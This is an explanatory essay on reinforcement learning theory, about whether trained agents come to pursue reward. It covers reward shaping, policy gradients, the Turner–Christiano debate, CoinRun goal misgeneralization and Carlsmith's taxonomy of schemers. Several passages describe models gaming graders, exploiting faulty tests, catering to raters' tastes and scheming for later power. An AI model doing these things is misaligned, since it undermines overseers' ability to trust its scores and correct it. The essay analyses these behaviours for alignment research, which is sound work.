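Under the potential-based reward, every complete ride from the first place to the goal earns exactly 9 more than under the original, so the best ride and the gap in reward between any two complete rides stay the same. But the two rewards affect training differently. If the trainers stop each attempt after nine steps, every attempt that hasn't reached the goal scores −9 under the original reward, and the learning algorithm has no basis for reinforcing promising attempts over bad ones. Under the potential-based reward, an attempt that ends at the fourth place scores 6 more than one that ends at the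 second, so the algorithm can reinforce the actions that led to the fourth place.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of situation $s$, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

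$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The extra return depends only on where and when the episode starts and ends. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the extra return reduces to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's choices can't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

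Turner's point is very clear when the potential of each place is the best return available from it, a choice that Klassen notes would make learning easy. For the bicycle these potentials are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. A step forward then earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, the last step earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and a step back earns −2. The best return from every place is now 0. Someone who read these rewards as a list of what the designer values would conclude that reaching the goal is worth nothing. But they are an excellent teaching signal, because they penalize every wrong step immediately.

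The same effects appear in neural networks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used PPO to train agents to cross a small grid through the one gap in a line of lava. The agents could see only the squares near them. Some got a reward only at the goal. Others also got potential-based rewards, computed from either the straight-line distance to the goal or the shortest walkable path. Apart from a small effect of the time limit, all three reward functions have the same best policy. With the wider of two fields of view, the average final success rate over ten runs was 76% with the goal reward alone, 61% with the straight-line potential added and 93% with the shortest-path potential added.

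The straight-line potential also more than doubled the share of early training episodes that ended in the lava, from 22.5% to 53.3%. The potential was negative across the grid and had to be zero wherever an episode ended, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned about 0.5 in extra reward, and the best step towards the goal only about 0.12. Over a complete episode, death and success bring the same extra return, so dying is never the best policy. An agent early in training was nonetheless more likely to do it. (The difference in learning speed between the straight-line potential and no shaping could be chance, but the advantage of the shortest path over the straight line held for both fields of view.)

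*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for language models. Suppose a grader gives −1 to gibberish that a model never writes, and 0.98, 0.99 and 1 to the three answers it does write. Even if this ranking is correct, the model learns very little from it, because its own answers get almost the same reward. Razin and colleagues proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the rewards for the model's own answers at the start. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate grader can therefore be a worse teacher than an inaccurate one, and a grader that works well for one language model can teach another very little, even though it ranks answers the same way for both.

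These results show that a reward function does more than rank outcomes, but the ranking still matters. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem is useful only because designers care which policy is best under their reward function. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave a bonus for progress without penalizing retreat, like the extra 3 for the bicycle, the agents went round in loops and did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs.

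Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, treat a reward function as an expression of human goals and show how bad the results of a small error in it can be. The trash robot can illustrate their example, which has three situations. The robot waits 100 steps on average for trash to arrive, holds a bag open for one step for a reward of −1, fills it for a reward of 20, and goes back to waiting. This earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose the designer decides that an open bag is a good sign and rewards it with 1 instead of −1. Doing the job now earns about 0.21 a step, but holding the bag open forever earns 1 a step. Holding it open forever is therefore the best policy under the new reward, though it is the worst under the original one.

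Marklund and colleagues add that common ways of learning a reward function from people's choices can produce this error. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health, and a learned reward function can mistake eating vegetables for the goal. Their argument is about the best policy under a reward function, and training may never reach that policy. In a case as simple as the bag, though, a robot that explores a little will probably find it. A designer who considered only the behavior each reward reinforces, and not which policy scores highest under the whole function, could easily miss this.

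### Whether "objective" is only a word

Chris van Merwijk, who had co-written an earlier paper on how training can produce a system with an objective of its own, thought that Turner's claim was partly a matter of vocabulary. By van Merwijk's definition, a criterion for reinforcing computations is an objective. He argued that denying this is a claim about the word "objective", not about the mathematics or the world. He and his co-authors had described training as having an objective while understanding that it only reinforces what a network does. Turner conceded that the difference might be one of terminology or framing, but said he would still have written their paper differently. The two also disagreed about who had made the point first.

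Van Merwijk is right that no experiment could show whether reward should be called an "objective", but the word affects what people infer. A reader who learns that a system's objective is reward may expect the system to want reward, or may assume that two reward functions with the same best policy are interchangeable. The lava experiment shows that the second inference is wrong, whatever reward is called.

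*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, proposes keeping the word "goal" but distinguishing two meanings. A *target state* is something an agent tries to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A *success metric* is a quantity that represents how valuable a state is. The post agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, so reward is not a target state, but holds that it is a success metric. Its main argument is that an agent that keeps learning while it acts must sometimes choose between what has worked so far and something new that might be better. The post argues that the agent needs a common measure of value to make this choice, and that reward provides it.

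This is a good argument about agents that estimate how much reward they might discover and explore when the estimate is high enough, because they use predicted reward to decide what to do. But many learning algorithms explore by adding random actions, which requires no such estimate. Also, in a policy-gradient system, the learning algorithm uses the reward to measure success, and the policy may never compute it. The distinction therefore helps most with the model-based agents that Turner's 2023 note leaves out.

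The 2023 reply that imagined the alien scientists makes a different objection. Its author would narrow Turner's claim to say that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily give a system that acts to maximize the reward function, and finds this narrower claim more obviously true but less interesting. The author then points out that the researchers who design the algorithms do have reward as a target. They want methods that reach high reward with little data and computing power, on many kinds of task, and they discard methods that don't. The author therefore guesses that a policy trained with Dreamer, a general-purpose method that learns a model of its environment, would look more like a reward maximizer than the policies that other researchers had trained just to study.

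This doesn't contradict Turner, since people can try to raise a score without building a machine whose goal is the score. But it does mean that "current methods" will change. If researchers keep the methods that collect the most reward, evidence from an older or weaker method may not apply to its successors.

After these objections, a narrower version of Turner's claim about reward functions still holds. Designers can state a goal with a reward function, and its ranking of policies matters most when training gets close to the best one. But even if the best policy is the one a designer wants, the designer does not yet know what a network will learn from the reward function, because that also depends on what the network can already do, what it tries, and how the rewards for those attempts differ.

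## What a training update reinforces, and whether it can teach an agent to want reward

Turner's prediction that trained agents won't primarily value reward depends on how policy-gradient methods change a network. Both sides accept the calculation behind these methods, but they disagree about what follows from it when the policy is a large network and the agent can't try every action.

### The policy gradient

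A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one episode: the situations $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ that the policy took in them. Spinning Up, an online course from OpenAI, writes the probability of a trajectory as

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\rho_0$ for the probability of each starting state, $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ for the probability of the next state given the current state and action, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$, the average return is $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)R(\tau)$. The learning algorithm needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the average return fastest.

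The derivation uses one trick from calculus. The gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau).$$

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum. Most terms of this sum, the ones for the starting situation and for the world's responses, don't contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. Only the policy's own log-probabilities remain:

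$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

To estimate this average, the training program runs some episodes. For each action the policy took, it computes the parameter change that would make that action more probable and multiplies the change by the return. The return appears only as this multiplier. The program doesn't need to calculate how the reward depends on the world, and an action the policy didn't take adds no term of its own to the estimate.

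*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1, a REINFORCE update is the same as an update from ordinary training on the model's own successful attempts, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeeded. Failed attempts contribute nothing to the update, so the model learns to imitate its successes.

Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that an action becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds the baseline. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, describes a widely used version called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the average reward of the other fifteen from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the group. If all 16 get the same reward, the group provides no training signal and the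 program draws new answers. The division also limits the effect of one very large reward. If one answer earns 10 and the other fifteen earn nothing, its multiplier is 4, the same as if it had earned 1,000.

### Turner's reading of the formula

Turner says reward chisels "cognitive grooves" into an agent, and gives the example of a person who goes for pizza after work. Before the first bite, the person has thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", and takes out a wallet at the counter. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain's learning process makes those thoughts and movements more likely in similar situations. None of the thoughts was about reward, so the person learns to go out for pizza with friends rather than to seek reward.

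If the person had also been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the bite would reinforce that thought too, and enough repetitions could produce someone who acts for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as a possible path to wireheading, but adds that even this person must also have been thinking about the shop and the food, so the bite would strengthen those thoughts as well.

The story goes further than the formula, which contains actions and parameters but no thoughts. The gradient changes every parameter that could have made the rewarded action more probable, including ones that contributed little to it this time. Turner's claim that training mostly builds on what the network already does is therefore about how networks learn, and doesn't follow from the formula alone. His example is an animal that already runs from wolves. If a bear frightens it, it can easily learn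 to run from large furry animals in general, because it already has most of what it needs to do so.

### The robot's button in numbers

A version of the trash robot with three possible actions shows how much depends on what the policy already does. In each episode the robot tidies, presses its own reward button or idles. It has a score $\theta(a)$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, $\pi(a)=e^{\theta(a)}/\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}$. For such a policy the expected gradient has a simple form, which Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, use in their analysis:

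$$\text{expected gradient on }\theta(a)=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An action gains when it pays better than average, and it gains in proportion to how often the policy already takes it. Suppose the button pays ten times as much as tidying, but the robot hardly ever touches it. The average reward is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10 = 0.201.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected gradient |
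|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.2 | 1 | 0.799 | 0.160 |
| Press the button | 0.0001 | 10 | 9.799 | 0.001 |
| Idle | 0.7999 | 0 | −0.201 | −0.161 |

The button is by far the best action, yet the push towards tidying is about 160 times stronger. The push towards the button never turns negative, because its reward of 10 is above any average the robot can reach. But the button's probability can still fall, because tidying's score rises faster. If the program followed the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1, the robot would be tidying in 99% of episodes after fewer than 60 updates, and the button's probability would have dropped to about a quarter of its starting value. That probability would keep falling to around four in a million before the larger reward made it rise. The button would become more likely than tidying only after more than 30,000 updates.

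Real training samples episodes rather than following the exact gradient, and the 0.001 in the table is an average of two very different cases. The button's score rises by almost 10 times the learning rate when the robot presses the button, and falls by a tiny amount when the robot tidies and earns a reward of 1. If the robot has a 0.0001 probability of pressing the button in each episode, the chance of no presses in 1,000 episodes is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. In a run with no presses, every update that changes the button's score lowers it.

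In the other 10% of runs, the outcome depends on the size of the step. With a learning rate of 1, a single press at the starting probabilities would raise the button's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.99, and the robot would be hooked. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same press would raise it to only about 0.0005. Turner's advice for the case of an early accident is to keep the button away from the system until it can predict what pressing it would do. (He expects that it would then avoid the button deliberately, which is a separate argument.)

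### Convergence theorems and the far-off drug

Convergence theorems give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to end up with the best policy for its reward. If they applied to real agents, the robot would always find the button in the end. Turner argues that they don't, and uses *value iteration* as his example. This method keeps a table with a value for every situation and recalculates each entry again and again:

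$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to. Suppose that taking a certain drug gives a reward of 1,000, but the drug is on the other side of the world, so that taking it would be a person's twentieth step from home. In the first round of calculation, only the situation right next to the drug gets a high value. Each later round carries the value one step further back. With $\gamma=0.9$, home has a value of at least $1000\times0.9^{19}$, or about 135, after twenty rounds. An ordinary life with a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10, so the best policy is to set off for the drug.

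Turner points out that people don't learn by value iteration, which works from a complete description of the world and so takes the drug into account before anyone has tried it. Related methods that learn from experience, such as Q-learning, are guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. An AI that tried every action even once would quickly destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real-world agents "even in spirit".

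For simple policy-gradient learners, though, Mei and colleagues proved a theorem that doesn't assume exploration. A softmax policy like the robot's, trained on sampled rewards with a small enough constant learning rate, will with probability 1 end up taking the best action almost all the time. It needs no exploration bonus, because the updates never shrink an action's probability fast enough for the policy to stop trying it for good. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate. It also describes more aggressive related methods that can settle on a poor action and never try another.

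Mei and colleagues also proved that reaching the guaranteed result can take a very long time. In some problems, the policy makes almost no progress towards the best reward for a period proportional to one over the best action's starting probability. For the robot's button, one over the starting probability is 10,000. In their simulations with ten actions, long plateaus appeared even when the best action started at 2% or 3%. The theorems also assume that the agent faces the same choice each time, from a fixed list of actions, and that no mistake ends the experiment.

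Turner's conclusion therefore fits a robot moving freely around a city much better than it fits a language model in a sandbox that engineers reset after each attempt. The model can try again after almost any mistake, and it gets many attempts. If it exploits its grader in one of 10,000 attempts, and the engineers sample 16 answers to each of 100,000 prompts, they should expect about 160 exploits for the learning algorithm to reinforce.

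Commenters on *Reward is not the optimization target* disagreed about how much incomplete exploration can explain. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thought it very important. He argued that perfect exploration would include an agent dropping an anvil on its own head, so any sensible design leaves some actions untried. An agent that has come to like finishing its task may therefore never encounter situations where reward doesn't match task completion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that this works only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave an example of a mismatch that arises without unusual exploration. When people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the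 rater will like.

Finnveden's example is the stronger challenge to Turner because the mismatch occurs in ordinary episodes. Pressing the button earns a huge reward but is rare, so training can easily miss it. Guessing the rater's taste can give a small advantage in nearly every episode, and policy-gradient methods are good at finding such advantages. Byrnes answered that other things need not be equal, since details such as regularization, which favours some kinds of network over others, can outweigh a slightly higher reward.

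### Whether a gradient towards caring about reward exists

Turner had asked how training could plausibly produce an agent that mainly pursues reward, and Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, suggested a mechanism. If engineers feed the reward into the agent as an input, a curious agent might notice that the reward varies with its own behaviour and consider trying to increase it. Even if the agent decides against this, a slight change to the network that reversed the decision would raise expected reward, so training should make that change.

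Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had led to the essay, replied that "the RL algorithm is not that clever". A policy-gradient method doesn't calculate what reward a modified agent would earn. If the agent never tries answering "good", there is no gradient towards that answer. Matthew "Vaniver" Gray disagreed. He imagined a single parameter that sets how hard the agent tries for reward, and thought that the mathematics obviously gives a gradient towards increasing it. Gray accepted that training can't reinforce particular actions the agent hasn't tried, but his claim was about the disposition behind the actions.

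A small calculation supports part of what each of them said. Suppose the robot begins a fraction $w$ of its episodes by thinking about what will earn reward, and relies on habit in the rest. If $r_R$ and $r_H$ are the average rewards of these two kinds of episode, and a single adjustable score sets $w$ through a softmax, the expected gradient on that score is

$$w(1-w)(r_R-r_H).$$

The button doesn't appear in this expression. If thinking about reward helps the robot tidy slightly better, earning 0.7 on average against 0.6 for habit, training will strengthen that thinking, as Gray expected. If $w$ is zero, the gradient is also zero, which is Pope's point. Once habit also earns 0.7, training no longer strengthens one over the other.

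Oliver Sourbut, another participant, pointed out an exception to Pope's rule. Training can strengthen an untried action as a side effect of how a network generalizes. In the table above, each action had its own score, but actions in a neural network share parameters. Suppose that raising one shared parameter by 1 adds 1 to the score for tidying and 5 to the score for the button. Each time the robot earns its reward for tidying, the update raises this parameter because that makes tidying more probable. Once the parameter has risen by 1, the button's probability has gone from 0.0001 to about 0.011, even if the robot has never pressed it. The figure of 5 is invented, and whether a real network contains such a parameter depends on what it has learned before.

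Turner objected that Gray had assumed "the whole ball game away" by starting with a network in which a small adjustment could make the agent care more about reward. He argued that a freshly initialized network has no such setting, and that many other changes would also make the rewarded action more probable. Simpler habits would form first and keep a concern for reward from developing. For example, an agent that already grabs and licks every lollipop it sees would gain little from also thinking about reward.

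This starvation follows from the softmax formula. When the robot tidies with probability 0.2, a rewarded episode raises the score for tidying by 0.8 times the learning rate. When it tidies with probability 0.99, the increase is only 0.01 times the learning rate. Whatever the network learns first therefore leaves little gradient for learning anything else. This protects the early habit only while that habit earns about as much reward as the alternatives the policy tries, so the argument works better against Dai's story than against Finnveden's rater, where the agent can earn more by catering to the rater's taste.

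Gray called starvation a real reason but a much more contingent one, because someone could design a training schedule that encourages caring about reward, and he expected someone to do so. He also thought that an agent would probably get hooked the first time it considered trying harder for reward. Turner asked why this doesn't happen to people. Gray answered that it does happen to some, such as heroin addicts, and that he found this more alarming than Turner did. Turner granted that if the machinery for pursuing reward were already in the network at the start, he would expect it to favour rewarding actions and grow into a substantial influence, but he mostly doubted that it would be there.

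### What pretraining changes

This doubt came from an argument that Turner later withdrew. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if thoughts about reward were present early, before other goals took hold, and that a system early in training has no such thoughts to reinforce. In the 2022 essay, he compared the worry that the robot will tidy for reward to the worry that, if it tidies a blue room, it will tidy to make the wall blue. He saw no reason to single out either thought.

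In December 2025 Turner wrote that he no longer endorsed this argument. He had been picturing a robot that learns everything from its reward button, and hadn't understood that pretraining would let a language model think about reward from the beginning. The argument still seems to apply to people, who come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models learn from their training text the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization spontaneously.

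The formula applies directly to these thoughts when a language model reasons in writing before it answers. Each word of the reasoning is an action with its own log-probability, and the learning algorithm multiplies all of them by the same reward. If the model writes "the tests probably check only three inputs" and its answer scores above average, that sentence becomes more probable in similar situations, even if it didn't affect the answer. Over many samples, the credit for sentences that don't affect the answer averages out to zero, while sentences that lead to better scores keep becoming more probable.

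Training can also strengthen a whole pattern of behaviour when only one part of it has earned reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labelled A and refuses if they are labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model picked each name about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. The model learned to be Alice nearly every time, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero, although the reinforcement learning had never included that label.

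If a pretrained model sometimes answers like someone trying to please a grader, and those answers score well on coding tasks, training could strengthen this behavior in the same way, along with whatever such a character does in other situations. The experiment suggests only that this could happen, because Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters themselves and gave each a name that determined everything else it did. Patterns of behavior in an ordinary pretrained model may be much less separate from one another.

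When two patterns earn the same reward, their starting probabilities matter most. Because the gradient is proportional to probability, a pattern that starts at 6% gets 1.5 times the push of one that starts at 4%. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, for a mixture of fixed policies trained on the exact gradient, the ratio between two equally good policies keeps growing in favour of the one that started out more likely. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by an AI safety research group, simulates how this could affect motives. In one example, a model may complete its tasks out of an aligned or a misaligned motive, and both do equally well in training. All the simulated runs look identical during training, but only the run in which the aligned motive started out more common behaves well in new situations.

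The post also covers a case closer to the robot's button, in which a hack always earns 1 and an honest approach averages 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks. If the hack starts out rare enough, a model trained with the exact gradient learns the honest approach first and moves to the hack only after prolonged training. With small samples, some runs find the hack early and learn it, even from starting points that look safe under the exact gradient. Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

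*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, models when thinking about reward would win out over habits suited to particular tasks. In its model, a single task favours thinking about reward if such thinking earns more from the start and habit doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster than habit does. Adding more kinds of task can help it further. A habit of tidying is no use for writing sonnets, but asking what the grader wants may help with both. With varied enough training, thinking about reward can come to dominate even if it starts out less probable, as long as it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do. Turner had mentioned the same possibility in 2022, using mazes and sonnets as his tasks, but added that varied training selects equally hard for agents that just do the rewarded activities.

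*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments on language models to test them. One is that getting better at a task by habit doesn't improve the model's performance when it thinks about reward. The post predicts that dropping this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, since the model could use the skills it had learned by habit. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if thinking about reward only works by drawing on those skills, and takes extra effort, training might do better to improve the skills directly.

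## Whether selecting for high reward selects for agents that want reward

A simpler argument for reward-seeking ignores individual updates and considers only which policies do well in training:

1. Training favours policies that get high reward.
2. Policies that aim at reward get the most reward.
3. So training will tend to produce policies that aim at reward.

Turner accepts the first line in *Reward is not the optimization target* but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. He compares training to evolution and points out that selecting for reward also selects for other things.

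### Evolution and genetic fitness

Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes by having offspring or helping relatives. Yet it has not produced animals whose goal is genetic fitness. People want food, sex, friends and healthy children, and many use contraception. Turner concludes that selecting for something does not always produce agents that aim at it. Reinforcement learning might still produce reward optimizers, but the selection argument alone can't establish that this is likely.

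One counterexample refutes a rule without showing how often the rule fails. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano agreed that people don't effectively maximize their genetic fitness. But he thought they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. On this view, evolution has partly produced the goal that Turner says it failed to produce.

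Early humans had no concept of a gene, so evolution could not strengthen thoughts about genetic fitness and worked through hunger and affection instead. A pretrained language model already knows about graders, so the analogy with evolution fits it less well than it fits a trash robot that starts from random parameters.

Byrnes asked why Christiano was discussing genetic fitness, since evolution works across generations and the dispute was about learning within one lifetime. The reward signal in a person's brain depends on things like hunger, sex and friendship, so a closer comparison is whether people come to want that signal above everything else. Most apparently don't, which favours Turner. Christiano also considered this weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward. He doubted, for example, that reward learning alone could explain people's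 fear of death or their desire for their children's success. Byrnes answered that the code of a model-based reinforcement learner also has many parts unrelated to reward, and that he would still call it a reinforcement learner. But he preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

Turner's other argument, which doesn't rely on biology, is that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always occurs with it. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that want reward, want to reach the goal, or want to reach red objects will all get the same score, so training doesn't favor the ones that want reward.

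*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The researchers used PPO to train neural network agents on many different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

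Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills but not the intended goal. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a trained agent with a program that moved right, up-right or down-right at random. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. The random program got it in 55.50%, because a player who keeps going right often runs into the coin. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

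In another of the 2021 experiments, the agent got reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys, which were a means to reward, even when the extra ones earned it nothing.

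Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such substitutes because they are simpler than the real target or give feedback more often. They also cite earlier work in which training on a substitute often helped agents with limited experience or computing power earn more of the true reward. This is a problem for the second line of the selection argument, because an agent that aims directly at reward may be worse at getting it.

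But neither goal in the coin experiment was reward itself. An agent that always went for the coin would have learned what its trainers intended, but it would be no more a reward optimizer than one that ran right. The networks also had no pretraining that could have taught them what a reward is. The experiment supports Turner's point that training can't select between goals that earn the same reward, but it doesn't show what happens when one goal earns slightly more.

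The researchers also tested this by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and the agents became much better at going for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents learned to get the coin anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner even though this no longer led exactly to the cheese. It stopped doing so only when the region was quite large. A small difference in reward can therefore change what an agent learns to pursue, but it doesn't always.

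### When the grader departs from the task

Christiano's main objection to Turner is that once an AI understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to select the first approach over time. The two approaches would do equally well only if reward matched the task perfectly. Finnveden's example of human raters, whose tastes an AI can almost always exploit a little, suggests that small mismatches will occur constantly.

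Suppose a language model attempts 1,000 coding tasks and can earn a reward of 1 on each. In 20 of them the grader departs from the task, for example because a test contains a wrong answer. A model that always does the task correctly earns 980. A model that always tries to predict the grader earns

$$1000 - e,$$

where $e$ is the number of times it predicts wrongly. It wins only if $e$ is less than 20. With 5 errors it earns 995 and beats the task-doer by 15. With 50 errors it earns 950 and loses by 30. (Real models also make ordinary coding mistakes, but if both make about equally many, these roughly cancel out.)

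This is why Christiano's argument applies to an AI with a sophisticated understanding of the world. A weak model that tries to predict what the grader will reward will often be wrong, and would earn more reward by writing correct code. As models improve, $e$ falls, while the number of departures stays at 20 unless somebody repairs the grader. If engineers cut the departures to 3, a model has to make fewer than 3 errors in 1,000 when predicting the grader to earn more reward than it would by writing correct code.

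A model can also exploit a faulty grader without thinking about the grader. Suppose 15 of the 20 departures have the same cause, such as tests that wrongly expect rounded numbers. A model that does the task but habitually rounds in those cases earns 995, so the grader-predictor now has to make fewer than 5 errors to beat it. Thinking about the grader therefore gives a model more of an advantage when the grader's mistakes are unrelated than when many of them are of the same kind.

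In reply to Christiano, Ngo pointed out that an agent that hasn't explored everything may learn goals other than reward before training reaches the optimal policy. He also asked why optimal policies were the most important case, if Christiano's claim was about them.

In the coding example, a small advantage can take a long time to matter. If the grader-predictor makes 10 errors, it earns 0.01 more per episode than the task-doer. Suppose the model starts out thinking about the grader in 1% of episodes and doing the task in the rest, and training adjusts only the balance between the two. With the exact gradient and a learning rate of 1, the model takes about 10,800 updates to reach the point where it thinks about the grader in half of episodes. If it starts at 10%, it takes only about 1,300. Engineers might well stop training before 10,800 updates, so a model that already thinks about graders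 fairly often when reinforcement learning begins is much more likely to reach that point.

Byrnes added that in an agent's early episodes, reward and task completion may be almost perfectly correlated. The agent could come to want task completion, reward or both, and he thought it was hard to predict which.

Turner and Christiano also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Christiano thought that if one model scores better than another, that is a strong mechanistic reason to expect gradient descent to find the better one. He compared the case to GPT-3, an early large language model. Someone might ask how training could get GPT-3 to think about the meanings of words if it began with only statistical associations between them, yet Turner wasn't surprised that it did. Turner replied that a better score explains why something *should* happen, whereas a mechanistic explanation traces the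 causes that make it happen. He also thought the comparison was imperfect, because next-word training supplies the correct output for every prediction and reinforcement learning does not.

Turner described an agent that learns to get through mazes. An update that makes it turn right at an exit, but not at a wall, has to build on something in the network that distinguishes exits from walls. He saw no similar reason for the agent to represent the place in a computer's memory where the reward is stored. This is convincing for a maze in which reaching the exit always earns the reward, but less so for the coding model, which can earn more by distinguishing faulty tests from sound ones. Training can therefore build up the model's knowledge of the grader, though it still doesn't require the model to think about a number in memory.

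### Several motives that earn high reward

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* later distinguished four kinds of model that training might produce, each with a different motive that could lead to good scores. A far more intelligent CoinRun player could be any of them. A *training saint* would want the coin, which is what training rewards. A *misgeneralized non-training-gamer* might want to reach the right-hand end. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* would want the reward that comes with the coin. A *schemer* would want power later on, for itself or other AIs, and would collect coins because it expected doing well in training to help it get that power.

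Selecting for high reward can also favor a schemer, a model that aims at reward throughout training but wants it only as a means to another goal. A schemer can get as much reward as any other model, so high reward doesn't show that a model wants reward for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks a very wide variety of long-term goals could motivate scheming, if scheming is a good way to gain power, whereas the other goals that fit good performance are much more specific. He estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training of a capable, goal-directed AI that understands its situation would produce one that performs well largely as a way to gain power.

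But Carlsmith also points out that counting possible goals can mislead. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal and keep checking for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning may reduce its reward. If training selects strongly enough against that loss of reward, the number of different goals schemers could have won't matter.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, gives a general way to make such comparisons. It treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that affect what the AI does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Predicting whether a motive will gain influence therefore requires working out how acting on it would affect reward.

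In one of the post's examples, an AI wants a high reward number to appear in the log files. If its best way to achieve this is to pass the tests, the motive will gain influence, because passing the tests also raises the reward used in training. If the AI can instead edit the logs without affecting that reward, the motive doesn't gain influence this way. Whether the motive is strengthened therefore depends on what the AI can do in a given training set-up.

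The post finds three groups of motives that could do as well as possible in a simple version of the model:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to selection, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that being selected would help them get later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

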